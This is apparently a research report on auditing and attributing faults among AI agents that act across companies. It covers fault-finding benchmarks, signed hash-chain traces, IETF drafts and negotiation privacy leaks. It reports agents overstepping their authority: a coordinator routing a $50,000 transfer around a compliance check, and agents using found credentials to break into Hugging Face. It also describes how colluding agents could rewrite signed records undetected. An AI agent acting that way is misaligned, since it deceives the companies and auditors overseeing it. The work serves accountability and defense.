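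Complete logs don't always identify the person responsible for an agent's action. Reid and colleagues note that an agent may act through an account that several people share, or serve many people without recording who requested each task. A company may also give its agents IDs without linking them to a responsible owner. Existing identity standards can close these gaps within one organization. Between organizations, the records may not be linked at all, which Reid and colleagues call a "broken attribution chain".

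### The same harmful runs with two sets of records

Liu and colleagues measured how much identifying the agent at fault depends on the records. They took runs in which an attack had succeeded and caused harm, and prepared two sets of records for each. The first contained what the protocol's software had recorded. The second added links that showed which participant an agent had selected, who had received each message, who had used its contents, and what had changed as a result.

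A language model then read each set and named the agent or agents at fault. It used the same instructions both times and did not see the correct answer.

The researchers scored its answers with a measure they call Audit-F1. Precision (P) is the share of the named agents that were really at fault, and recall (R) is the share of the agents at fault that the model named. The score for one run is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

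Suppose the sales agent alone caused the late delivery, but the model names both the sales agent and the warehouse agent. Precision is 1/2 and recall is 1, so the score is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. Naming only the sales agent would score 1, and naming only the warehouse agent would score 0. If the model gave each of these answers once in three such cases, its average score would be about 0.56, or 56%. A run with a missing trace scores 0.

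| Protocol | Audit-F1 with the protocol's own records | Audit-F1 with the added links |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| ANP | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| BCS | 69.0% | 92.6% |
| Average | 29.7% | 95.5% |

For the $50,000 transfer that bypassed its compliance check, the A2A records contained the messages, the completed tasks and the final approval. But they did not connect the coordinator's choice of an unauthorized service to the earlier suggestion from a third agent, RouteAdvisor. The added links showed which service should have received the request, which one the coordinator selected, and how that service's answer changed the payment.

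ANP's records showed how agents looked up one another's identities, logged in and made calls, but not which agent then used a result or how. A model guessing among the participants would occasionally be right, so a score of exactly zero suggests that the model often named no agent, or that many traces were counted as missing.

BCS did best on its own records because its messages pass through a central service that records which agents took part, which session each message belonged to and where it went. Its log therefore combines much of the information that A2A and ANP leave in separate places.

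Even the central log had a large gap. The BCS records scored between 80.0% and 86.7% on four of the five classes of attack, but 11.1% on attacks involving identity, such as an agent getting itself chosen for a job it had no authority to do. The log recorded that the agent had joined the session, but not why another agent had chosen it or whether it had authority for that role. Adding this information raised the score on identity attacks to 88.9%.

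### Could a real company reach these scores?

The researchers could observe every agent, but a company in a real chain can observe only its own, so it could not produce the fuller records alone. In the pump purchase, the factory could record why its agent chose the supplier, but only the supplier could record what the sales agent did with the warehouse's stock figure. Both companies would have to log these details before anything went wrong and then share them. The researchers designed the attacks and the records, so the same records may score below 95.5% on unfamiliar faults.

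A single company would probably also have less information than the plain A2A records contain, which covers events on the connections between agents, changes in the tasks and the final result. Liu and colleagues don't describe limiting these records to one participant's files, so the records seem to combine what several companies would hold separately.

In the transfer case, the coordinator's operator might have most of the relevant messages, because the coordinator received the suggestion and sent the redirected request. But the compliance agent never received a request, so its operator might not know the transfer had taken place. A company in that position would do worse than the 20.0% average for A2A.

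The BCS score is the most realistic of the three, because the operator of the central service could hold all those records itself. Companies that use the service would need the operator's cooperation to get them.

### How accuracy changes when part of the trace is missing

Identifying the agent at fault is hard even when one team runs every agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 study called Who&When, which collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%.

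Chen and colleagues suspected that the logs were part of the problem, because they contained what agents wrote but not what the agents had read beforehand. They estimated that such logs were not enough for developers to reliably find the cause in at least 21% of the Who&When cases. They then collected 220 failures with full records from three agent systems, removed different parts of the records, and had an AI agent search the rest for the cause.

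| Records available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without the task and system details | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Removing the inputs and system details lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points for identifying the agent and 13 for identifying the step, a much larger relative loss for the step. An output can show that the sales agent promised 200 pumps, but the investigator needs the agent's input to tell whether it received a wrong stock figure or misread a correct one. Even the last row includes outputs from every agent, while a company in a chain usually has only its own agents' outputs and those its neighbors send it.

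The investigating agent also had the correct answer to each task. Without the answers, its accuracy on full traces fell to 59% for identifying the agent at fault and 26% for identifying the faulty step. Letting it rerun the system from a suspicious step raised step accuracy from 30% to 33%, but a factory normally can't rerun its supplier's agent.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find in one of the three systems, Microsoft's Magentic-One. Accuracy in identifying the decisive step was 8% when that step came in the first third of a run and 52% when it came in the last third. An early mistake, such as dividing up the task badly, may cause no visible trouble until much later. In a cross-company chain, the trouble could appear at a company that never dealt with the one that caused it.

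Zhu and Pu tested newer models on 312 artificial runs, 216 of them faulty. In each run, a group of software components has to update a record. In a faulty run, one component picks a valid reference to the wrong record, such as an outdated version. A later component follows the reference and updates the wrong record, and a final check reveals the mismatch. A compliance verdict that covers an earlier pump offer can cause similar trouble.

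With full records, the five models found the faulty step in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did best. When Zhu and Pu kept only the general fields that match the OpenTelemetry logging toolkit, the models still detected nearly every failure, but none found the faulty step in more than 0.5% of cases. In about 99% of their answers, they named the later update to the wrong record instead. A company that logs more than these fields could do better.

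The most important information was what each component had decided. When Zhu and Pu removed only this information, every model's accuracy at identifying the faulty step fell to zero. Removing the information about where references came from and what they pointed to left accuracy between 9.0% and 66.0%.

A company might not have to share everything its agents did, however. Records of who acted, what they decided, where their information came from and what the final check found were enough to identify the agent at fault with 86.1% to 100% accuracy. But the company could be least willing to share the decisions, since a sales agent's decisions might reveal the company's pricing rules.

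These high scores come from artificial faults that follow a fixed pattern. With the full records, the same five models found the decisive step in only 9.6% to 24.3% of 218 natural failures from the collection by Chen and colleagues. After Zhu and Pu removed the content, the models found it in none. The researchers had shortened long inputs, which may have made the task harder.

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) makes a related criticism of logs that record what agents exchanged but not which information each result depended on. It proposes making text traceable to its source as agents generate it, so that investigators have to guess less afterwards.

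### When the evidence fits two suspects

An investigator with partial records may also blame the wrong company. Zhu and Pu tested this with pairs of runs that had different faulty steps but looked the same in the available records, so the correct response was that the evidence was insufficient.

When the records were sparse, no model named a culprit. When they contained more detail but still couldn't separate the two possibilities, the results varied widely:

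| Model | Named a culprit anyway | After instructions to rule out alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

The extra instructions also made GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly report insufficient evidence more often, in 34.0% of the cases it could have solved, up from 24.3%. A factory that used one of the weaker models to investigate its late pumps could get a confident answer that the warehouse was at fault, even though the records were equally consistent with the supplier being at fault.

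### When two logs disagree

Even complete logs from both companies may not settle a dispute. Suppose the factory's agent rejects the supplier's offer because the file is damaged, but the supplier insists that it sent an intact one. Each company can produce a copy that supports its account, but either could have altered its copy, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal which company was lying.

Laws and colleagues explain that only a trusted third party that saw the exchange could tell a bad message from a false accusation. A marketplace that carries the messages could compare both companies' copies with its own. If the companies exchange messages directly, there may be no such third party.

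One solution is to blame the link between the two agents in a dispute, which makes both suspects. If one agent keeps appearing in disputes with different partners while the others have few disputes, suspicion gradually falls on that agent. This is little help to a factory and a supplier that have dealt with each other only once.

Laws and colleagues handle missing work in the same way. If a task never reaches its user, an auditor collects the longest valid record it can find and blames both the last sender and the agent that was due to receive the task. For example, if a factory's order to a supplier is missing, the supplier may have ignored it or the factory may never have sent it. They assume that the network delivers every message between honest agents. If a real network lost the order, an auditor following this rule would blame two companies that had done nothing wrong.

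The researchers also tested an auditor on full traces that the agents had signed. Its suspects included the bad agent 98% of the time, averaged over 13 kinds of attack. Its average precision was lower, at 83%, mainly because four of the attacks showed up as a fault on a link, which led the auditor to blame an innocent agent too. When the bad agent passed on a false intermediate result, which left no fault on a link, the auditor named it 83% of the time.

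For attacks without a technical violation, the auditor relied on a language model. Its instructions stated that exactly one agent was malicious and required it to choose one even if none looked suspicious. The model therefore could not answer that the two companies had made an honest mistake, such as interpreting a deadline differently. The experiment didn't measure how often the model would accuse an innocent company after such a mistake.

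## Can signed records join the separate views?

Signed records can prove which messages the agents in a chain sent and in what order, even if the companies don't trust each other's logs. They can't prove that a message was true or that its sender had the authority to make a deal. Designs for connecting records across companies are still prototypes and proposals.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. A standard method called SHA-256 turns any text, whether one word or a whole contract, into a string of 256 bits. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing even one comma produces a different one. Nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so two companies can check that they hold the same document by comparing hashes.

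A digital signature ties a message to a key. As with the payment mandates, the sender signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

In a hash chain, each message includes the hash of the one before it. If someone later changes a message, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next message. An attacker can't replace the stored hash without invalidating the next sender's signature, which covers it.

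A hash could also tie the compliance verdict to one version of the pump offer. The signed verdict would include the hash of the offer the compliance agent checked, and the factory's software would compare that hash with the hash of the offer it was about to accept.

A hash chain can also settle some disputes about timing. If the sales agent's promise of 200 pumps includes the hash of the warehouse's report of empty shelves, the report came first, even if one company's clock was slow. Without that hash, the chain doesn't show whether the report had arrived by then.

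### The verified execution trace

Laws and colleagues used signatures and hashes to build a record of a whole task, which they call a verified execution trace. The trace suits teams of agents like those in their attack experiments, where each one does part of the task and passes the rest on.

Suppose the employee wants a checked offer for 200 pumps by noon on Friday, and the agents work in a line. The procurement agent writes the specification, the sales agent makes an offer, and the compliance agent checks it and reports to the employee. Every message has the same ten fields. The sales agent's message might look like this:

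| Field | Symbol | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Task identifier | ID | Pump request 71 |
| Time | ts₂ | Thursday, 10:05 |
| Step | 2 | Step two |
| Deadline | D | Friday, 12:00 |
| Sender | A₂ | Sales agent |
| Receiver | A₃ | Compliance agent |
| Completed work | Qc | An offer of 200 pumps at €240 each, with the standard seal |
| Remaining work | Qr | Check the certificates and the sanctions lists |
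| Allowed agents | P | The procurement, sales and compliance agents |
| Hash of the previous message | H(m₁) | The hash of the procurement agent's message |

In symbols, the message at step i and its signature are

mᵢ = (ID, tsᵢ, i, D, Aᵢ, Aᵢ₊₁, Qc, Qr, P, H(mᵢ₋₁))

σᵢ = Sign(H(mᵢ)), using the private key of agent Aᵢ.

The whole task produces four messages:

- **Message 0:** The employee writes the request, the deadline and the list of allowed agents, signs the message and sends it to the procurement agent. There is no earlier message to hash.
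- **Message 1:** The procurement agent adds the specification and the hash of message 0, signs, and sends both messages to the sales agent.
- **Message 2:** The sales agent adds its offer and the hash of message 1, signs, and sends all three messages to the compliance agent.
- **Message 3:** The compliance agent adds its verdict and the hash of message 2, signs, and returns all four messages to the employee.

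Before starting work, each agent checks what it has received. It can verify only the last sender's signature or, as the researchers recommend, every signature and hash in the chain. It also confirms that the sender and receiver are on the allowed list, that nobody has changed the employee's deadline, and that the deadline hasn't passed. Finally, it checks whether it has already accepted this step of this task, so that nobody can resend an old order and make it do the work twice.

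In the original pump purchase, the factory dealt with each of the other companies separately, so the records would branch. Laws and colleagues describe an extension that lets a message include the hashes of several earlier messages, but they tested only tasks that agents passed along one at a time.

### If step two goes wrong

An auditor who receives the finished record repeats the checks on every message. The result depends on what happened at step two.

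| What happens | What the auditor finds | Whom the auditor names |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the price after the sales agent signs | The signature doesn't match the message | The sales agent and the compliance agent |
| The sales agent writes a later deadline into its own message | A valid signature on a deadline that differs from the employee's | The sales agent |
| The sales agent never passes the task on | The deadline has passed, and the longest valid record ends with message 1 | The procurement agent and the sales agent |
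| The sales agent signs two different offers as step two | Two valid signatures for the same task and step | The sales agent |

Someone might also cut message 2 out of the finished record. The step numbers would jump from 1 to 3, and the hash in message 3 wouldn't match the message before it. Message 1 would name the sales agent as its receiver, but the next message would come from the compliance agent. The auditor could ask the sales agent for the missing message.

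The last row of the table covers a supplier that shows the compliance firm one offer and the factory another. Each version might look fine alone, so the auditor needs both. The auditor can ask every allowed agent for all the versions that agent has seen. This lets the auditor detect a double offer afterwards, but the protocol can't stop the supplier from sending one.

The protocol assumes that an honest agent signs only one message per step, so a revision would need its own step number. If the supplier's software crashed and its model then wrote a slightly different offer for the same step, the supplier would look guilty of fraud.

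### What the researchers proved

The main theorem covers messages from honest agents. An attacker can't make the auditor accept a message that an honest agent never signed, or put a different message in front of one that an honest agent did sign. To do either, the attacker would have to forge a signature or find two messages with the same hash, and the theorem assumes that both are practically impossible.

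A broken link between two agents proves only that at least one of them has misbehaved. If the compliance agent rejects message 2 because of a bad signature, either the sales agent signed it incorrectly or the compliance agent rejected a correct signature. As in the dispute over the damaged file, the record can't show which happened.

PeerReview, an older system, avoids leaving an innocent party under suspicion, but it needs outside witnesses. Computers record all their signed messages in logs that the witnesses check, and the owner of a correctly working computer can always disprove a false accusation. *AUDITA* (2026), another design for auditing agents, traces signed logs back to PeerReview.

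The results of Laws and colleagues also depend on several assumptions:

- The user who requests the task is honest.
- Everyone trusts the auditor.
- Bad agents don't work together.
- Messages between honest agents arrive unchanged, and any delays and clock errors stay within a known limit.
- A public directory links each key to the right agent.

Some of these would be hard to guarantee between companies. The employee works for the factory, which could be a party to the dispute. If the sales agent and the compliance agent worked together, they could write new versions of messages 2 and 3 and sign both before the employee saw the originals, and the finished chain would pass every check.

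The directory matters just as much, because if the supplier registered its own key under the warehouse company's name, it could sign messages as the warehouse.

### How well the auditor did

Laws and colleagues ran their auditor on records from their 13 kinds of attack. Software first checked the signatures and hashes. If those checks found nothing, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol read a summary of each step and flagged an agent as bad.

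If the auditor names two agents and one is guilty, recall is 100% and precision is 50%.

| Attack | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the task | 100% | 50% |
| Altering the record of completed work | 100% | 50% |
| Padding the task with extra text | 100% | 50% |
| Making all work pass through the bad agent | 100% | 50% |
| Passing on a false intermediate result | 83% | 83% |
| Always choosing the weakest agent | 92% | 92% |
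| Getting another agent to give a false answer | 99% | 99% |
| Each of the other six attacks | 100% | 100% |
| **Average of all 13** | **98%** | **83%** |

The link faults in the first four rows account for the whole gap between the two averages. In each of these attacks, the bad agent changed text that someone else had already signed, so the next agent could catch the change while the task was running. If the auditor had named only the guilty agent in these four attacks, average precision would also have been 98%.

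Catching these attacks early could matter more to a company than identifying a single culprit, because its agent can then reject the altered task before acting on it.

In the other nine attacks, the bad agent followed the protocol and every signature was valid. The signed record gave the model complete and reliable evidence, but the model still had to decide which agent looked malicious. Its success depended heavily on its instructions. On seven of these attacks, average recall was 64% with instructions adapted from the Who&When study, which was about finding the agent whose mistake had caused the wrong answer. Recall rose to 96% with instructions that described an attacker's possible aims.

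The difference was largest when the bad agent stole another agent's records of past tasks. Recall rose from 14% to 100%, probably because such a theft doesn't need to cause a wrong answer.

The signatures and hashes added milliseconds per task, which was negligible compared with the time the language models took. When the model had to judge a record, the audit took about 3.3 seconds on average.

The test did not measure false alarms because the model had to name a culprit every time. Laws and colleagues chose this setup partly because they expect users to request an audit only when something seems wrong. But if nine in ten of those audits involved honest mistakes, a model that followed these instructions would wrongly accuse an agent of an attack in all nine. Before using the auditor to assign blame, a company would need to test it on ordinary failures and let it answer that nobody attacked.

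### What a valid signature can't show

A signed statement can still be false. The warehouse's agent could sign a message that 200 pumps are in stock when the shelves are empty. The signature would make it hard for the warehouse company to deny making the statement, which would help the factory show where the error entered the chain. But an auditor would need other evidence, such as a stock count, to know that there was an error.

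Putting the record on a blockchain doesn't solve this problem. *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* (Li, 2025) proposes storing hashes of signed agent logs on a shared ledger so that nobody can change the logs unnoticed. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys such designs and warns that a blockchain can't determine whether an agent's information is true or its reasoning is correct.

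A signed message, like a payment mandate, can be valid even if nobody had the authority to make the deal. The list of allowed agents proves only that the employee let the sales agent take part.

The agent's reasons are missing too, because the message has no field for them. Signatures on an order also would not show that the two companies understood its deadline differently.

A signed trace also covers only the agents that take part in it. The payment firm's tool server wouldn't sign a message in the chain, so the trace would show the payment only if an agent reported it. Hugging Face couldn't have used this protocol to find out whose agents had broken in, since an intruder has no reason to sign its messages.

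The verified execution trace also reduces privacy, because every agent receives all the earlier messages. If the employee's request mentions the €50,000 limit, the sales agent can read it before setting a price. The teams in the experiment already passed along the original task and all completed work, so the protocol exposed only a little more information. The change would be much bigger for companies that now send each other only requests and results.

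### Separate logs that others can check

Other designs leave each company's records where they are. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes one in which organizations share only their public keys. When the procurement agent sends a request, the supplier's system checks who the agent is and whether its request is allowed. It also confirms that the supplier's own agent is running the approved model, tools and prompt.

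The supplier then logs the action in its own signed hash chain. The entry records the agent that made the request, the model that acted, the time and the tool, but only a hash of the data sent to the tool. If the supplier later showed that data to an auditor, the auditor could hash it and check that the result matched the hash in the entry.

A hash may not hide a simple number such as a price. Someone could hash every whole-euro amount up to €50,000 and look for a match, unless the software combined the price with a secret random value before hashing it.

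A company that keeps both its log and the key that signs it could also rewrite the log from the beginning and sign it again. Other companies could detect this if they had kept an earlier hash from the log. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a company could share such evidence without opening its log by publishing a signed pointer to a record, with hashes and a few details that aren't sensitive.

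In *InterSAGE*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the signing key in a protected component that the agent's own software can't read. The component signs an entry for every tool call, hand-off, message and payment, and each entry includes the hash of the one before. Someone who hijacked the sales agent could make it take new actions but couldn't rewrite the entries for its past ones.

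InterSAGE connects the separate logs through identity. A global registry certifies each agent's developer, code, operator and setting, so the factory could check an entry from a supplier it had never dealt with. The design depends on everyone trusting the registry and the protected component. It also doesn't prevent a hijacked agent from misusing its legitimate powers, such as placing orders within its budget.

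A different approach is to get the record from the company on the other side of the boundary. Emirdag (2026), in *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, points out that an operator can change the logs it controls, and argues that someone else should hold the evidence. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, describes Sello, a protocol in which the service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt for what it observed, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log.

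In the pump purchase, the payment firm would issue a receipt for each payment request, so the factory could find any payment that the procurement agent left out of its own log. This would fill the gap that the verified execution trace leaves around tool servers, but only if the payment firm issued the receipts.

### Drafts at the IETF

The IETF has received several proposals for a common standard. The most detailed one for audits, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be canceled. None of the separate logs shows which of the three agents caused the mistake.

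Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that every participant keep its own records but attach the same trace ID. Each record would also name the event that led to it, the agent that acted and the person it acted for. This information would travel with each request, in an access token or a web header. The proposal would extend ordinary distributed tracing, which tracks requests but doesn't record who authorized them.

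The draft has four types of record, covering conversations, actions, hand-offs of authority and changes in permission. In the server purchase, the permission records would show an auditor which spending limit applied when the buyer's agent closed the deal.

Companies could add stronger evidence for important records. A public log that nobody can edit could prove that a record existed at a certain time. Special hardware or an outside service could provide evidence of what software was running when the agent acted.

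However, a company that received the shared ID could learn roughly how large the task was and which agents had worked on it. The draft therefore suggests that a company replace the list of earlier participants with a code before sending a request outside the company. Only that company could then link the code to the names, so an auditor would need its help.

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design doesn't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the operators work together to hide it. The design also can't detect whether the model behind an agent is misaligned.

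Other drafts cover parts of the same problem:

- King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026), in *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, would require each request to carry the identities of the original requester and every agent in between. The warehouse company could then see that the stock request came from the factory.
- Cui (2026), in *Cross-Domain Interoperability Framework for AI Agent Collaboration*, would put a gateway between companies to collect and match their audit records. The gateway would become a hub, with a much wider view than any of the companies.
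- Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, sets out a common log format with a hash chain and optional signatures. *AUDITA* notes that an IETF format of this kind has a single writer and no receipts, so it can protect one company's log without connecting it to another's.

### What exists today

Hashes and signatures already protect ordinary web traffic, and public logs record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Designs that combine these tools to audit several companies' agents are at an earlier stage.

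| Design | How it connects the records | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Verified execution trace, from Laws and colleagues | The signed chain travels with the task | Research prototype, tested on simulated attacks |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | Separate signed logs, with shared public keys | Tested in simulation |
| Sello, from Figuera | Receipts from the service that receives a call | Protocol design, with speed tests of its cryptography |
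| InterSAGE, from Zou and colleagues | Separate signed logs, with a shared identity registry | Proposal; full proofs and performance tests to follow |
| Audit architecture from Kühlewind and Birkholz | Separate records with a shared trace ID | Proposal; even the field names are placeholders |

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which includes a log protected by hashes, may be the closest thing to a ready product. Its documentation, the *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, is still marked as a draft. A company could use such a log to protect its own records, but an auditor could join them with suppliers' records only if the suppliers kept compatible logs.

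Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and a draft lapses after six months unless someone renews it. The February version of Cui's draft expired in August, and the March version of King and colleagues' draft expired in September. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) has backing from staff at Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and the identity company Okta. It explains how to identify agents with existing standards and doesn't define a new protocol.

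In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a session on agent audits, but the IETF declined the request on July 6, 2026. At a meeting later that month, participants strongly supported starting a working group on agent communication but rejected its proposed scope, according to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*. For now, a factory and a supplier that want to join their records would have to agree on a format themselves.

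## How much can companies share when they compete or owe others secrecy?

Companies can often prove one agreed fact to each other, such as that an order is within budget, without opening their logs. Investigating an unexpected failure usually requires sharing much more information, which competitors have good reasons to refuse. Even an agent that keeps its instructions secret can reveal them through the prices it offers. Researchers have built several tools to limit these leaks, but most versions for agents were still prototypes in 2026.

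### Why companies keep records private

The pump supplier's instructions to its sales agent may include the supplier's lowest price and its discounts for large customers. A competitor could copy these rules, and a customer who read them would ask for the biggest discount straight away.

Other secrets belong to customers. *Distributed Agent Reasoning Across Independent Systems With Strict Data Locality* (2025) shows how agents from a clinic, an insurer and a network of specialists can work together through short written requests while each organization keeps its own records. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, limits the use of personal data to what a task needs. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026), a trading agent has to show that a client's order is within a limit. The checking agent needs only a yes or no, so sending it the amount would disclose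 too much.

A company may also be willing to share its logs but not free to do so. A law firm, for example, can't show its agent's logs to a client's opponent just because the logs would help find a software fault.

Security is another reason to limit sharing. Agents gather sensitive information over many sessions and hold credentials for other services, as Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) explain in *When Agents Handle Secrets*. Anyone who found a working credential in a log could use it, much as OpenAI's agents used credentials they found in public to break into Hugging Face. An agent's instructions could also show an attacker which requests it checks and which it lets through. A detailed log duplicates the sensitive information it records, so a company that keeps better records for investigators has more to lose in a break-in.

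### Three hotels and one budget

Eberhardt and Habiba examined how these concerns affect a shared record. In their example, an airline needs 300 rooms for stranded passengers and has a budget of 200,000 UAE dirhams (AED). Its agent makes deals with three competing hotels.

| Hotel | Rooms | Final price per room | Total | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | AED 600 | AED 72,000 | AED 128,000 |
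| B | 100 | AED 580 | AED 58,000 | AED 70,000 |
| C | 80 | AED 650 | AED 52,000 | AED 18,000 |

Each hotel may see the airline's request to it, the offers it exchanges with the airline, the acceptance and its own confirmation. It may not see the other hotels' offers, the airline's budget or the number of rooms the airline still needs.

The airline needs all 300 rooms that the three hotels have between them. Without that secrecy, Hotel C could learn both this and that the airline has AED 70,000 left. It could then raise its price from AED 650 per room to AED 875, the most the airline could afford.

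Eberhardt and Habiba hoped that a shared, signed record would let every participant check how a decision came about. But the airline can't put the three deals in one record that the hotels can read. It has to open a separate thread with each hotel and keep a private record that links to all three. The threads don't link back, so nothing in Hotel A's thread shows that the other deals exist.

An auditor working for Hotel A could therefore reconstruct only Hotel A's deal, just as if the hotel and the airline had exchanged signed messages directly. Better access controls would not change this, because the airline needs to hide the connection between the deals.

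The shared record might still help inside the airline. A finance employee who joined later could see why Hotel A got AED 600 per room and Hotel C got AED 650, even if the agent that made the deals was no longer running. But ordinary logs could provide the same benefit if they recorded how the deals were connected, and the study did not compare the shared record with such logs.

This was a design study with invented figures, and the commercial parts of the system don't exist yet. Eberhardt and Habiba also examined only counterparties that compete. The factory, the pump supplier and the compliance firm, by contrast, all want the safety check to cover the right offer, so they could agree to share a record of each version of the offer with the price left out.

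### How a price gives away a secret

The airline also has to control what its agent sends each hotel. In the design, a private planning agent has the budget and all the offers, and a separate agent communicates with the hotels. Software between the two agents releases only approved details, such as the airport, the dates and the number of rooms.

This works for the first request. Eberhardt and Habiba tried each of 18 approved requests with 48 different sets of private information, and the private information never changed the outgoing message.

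Bargaining is different because a company can receive an offer that depends on a competitor's bid, even if it never sees that bid. In the example, Hotel A first asks for AED 640 per room, and the airline offers 560 because Hotel B has offered 580. If the airline always offered 12.5% less than the asking price, it would also offer 560, but Hotel A could learn nothing about the other hotels from it.

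A filter on outgoing fields can't prevent this, because a price is an approved field and 560 is a reasonable price. Eberhardt and Habiba demonstrate the problem with a message that asks for 20 + s rooms, where s is a secret that is either 0 or 1. Both 20 and 21 pass the filter, but a hotel that knows the pattern can read the secret from the number.

The airline could limit the leak by restricting the prices its agent can offer. A message with k possible values can carry at most log₂ k bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the agent could offer only AED 560, 580, 600 or 620, each counter-offer would reveal at most two bits. Further rounds could reveal more, and the airline would sometimes have to offer more than it wanted to.

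*AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a system from the bank J.P. Morgan that encrypts what agents send each other, uses a stricter rule. By default, only someone who may see every piece of private data behind a result can read that result. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than $100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. The answer would tell her something about Charlie's salary, so the rule stops her from reading it. In the airline example, the rule would prevent the leak, but it would also stop Hotel A from reading the airline's counter-offer.

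### What a series of offers reveals

An agent can also reveal its limit over several rounds. In *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026), an agent negotiates a health insurance premium for someone who can pay up to $3,000. It offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The shrinking steps suggest a limit near $3,000, even though the agent never states one and encryption protects the figure.

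Rani tested this on 3,000 simulated negotiations between two parties, with secret limits from $2,000 to $8,000. The agent's offer in round t of T was

offer = S + (L − S) × (t/T)^α,

where S is a starting figure, L is the secret limit and α sets how quickly the agent gives way. With S = $2,400, L = $3,000, three rounds and α = 1, the offers would be $2,600, $2,800 and $3,000.

Three prediction programs used the offers and their timing to estimate the agent's limit. Their estimates were within 5% of the possible range in about 82% to 83% of cases, compared with about 10% for always guessing the middle. When the agent added random amounts to its offers, mostly in the early rounds, their accuracy fell to between 33% and 40%. A program that adapted to the random amounts was only slightly more accurate than one of the same type that had not, at 34.1% compared with 32.5%.

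The protection had a cost. The share of negotiations that succeeded fell from 97% to 90%, and they took about 1.4 times as long.

The original agents' limits were unusually easy to infer, because the last offer an agent could make was the limit itself. An agent that stopped earlier might reveal less. But the programs only observed the negotiations, while a real supplier could make offers designed to find the limit, or compare many negotiations with the same factory.

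Language models can also hint at secrets in what they write. In *MAGPIE* (2025), a test of agents in group negotiations, agents often revealed part of a secret or hinted at it. They revealed the whole secret less often, but a skilled opponent can work out a secret from a hint.

### Six ways to share less

Silence Laboratories' *Introducing AP3* describes the usual options as sharing data and losing confidentiality, withholding it and losing insight, or relying on a third party. The company develops privacy software, so it has an interest in presenting all three as bad. The table lists six arrangements that could reduce the conflict between sharing data and keeping it confidential.

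| Arrangement | What it hides | Main cost | Maturity for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids | Each bid, from the other bidders | No bargaining after the bids | Long-established in ordinary procurement, but not part of the airline design |
| Proof of one fact | Everything except that fact | The companies must choose the fact in advance | Working prototype for use inside one organization |
| Joint computation | Each company's input | Too slow for large language models | Early software for comparing lists |
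| Secure hardware | The whole negotiation | Trust in the hardware, and possible loss of evidence | Hardware is on sale; tests of negotiating agents were simulated |
| Auditor with sealed access | The records, until a dispute | Trust in the auditor | Prototype that checks the form of messages |
| Hub | Each deal, from everyone except the hub | The hub's power, and the damage if someone breaks in | Central services exist; the audit tests were simulated |

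### Sealed bids in place of bargaining

Eberhardt and Habiba suggest using sealed bids to avoid the leak. Each hotel makes one offer by a deadline, and the airline chooses by rules it has announced in advance. Because the airline makes no counter-offer, Hotel A can't use one to infer Hotel B's bid.

The airline would lose the chance to bargain. If Hotels A, B and C bid AED 640, 580 and 650, it would pay AED 186,800 in total, or AED 4,800 more than in the example. The hotels might bid lower if they knew they could bid only once.

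An auction's payment rule can also reveal a rival's bid. In one common type of auction, the buyer pays the winner the second-lowest bid, which encourages bidders to state their true price. But the winner then learns from the payment exactly what a rival bid. Paying each hotel its own bid avoids this.

The hotels would still have to trust the airline not to open the bids early and leak them to a favored hotel. Each hotel could instead send a hash of its bid combined with a secret random value, and reveal the bid and the value only after the deadline.

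### Proofs that reveal one fact

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Gopalakrishna built a system that adds such proofs to both MCP and A2A messages. In the trading example, it works in three steps:

1. The agent sends a commitment, C = vG + rH. Here v is the amount of the order, r is a secret random number, and G and H are fixed public values. The commitment hides v, but the agent can't later pretend that it stood for a different amount.
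2. The checking software uses C and the known limit L to calculate a commitment to L − v, still without learning v.
3. The agent proves that L − v is not negative, which means the order is within the limit.

Making a proof took 6.2 milliseconds and checking it took 1.0. The proof was 608 bytes long. Time and size are therefore not the main obstacles.

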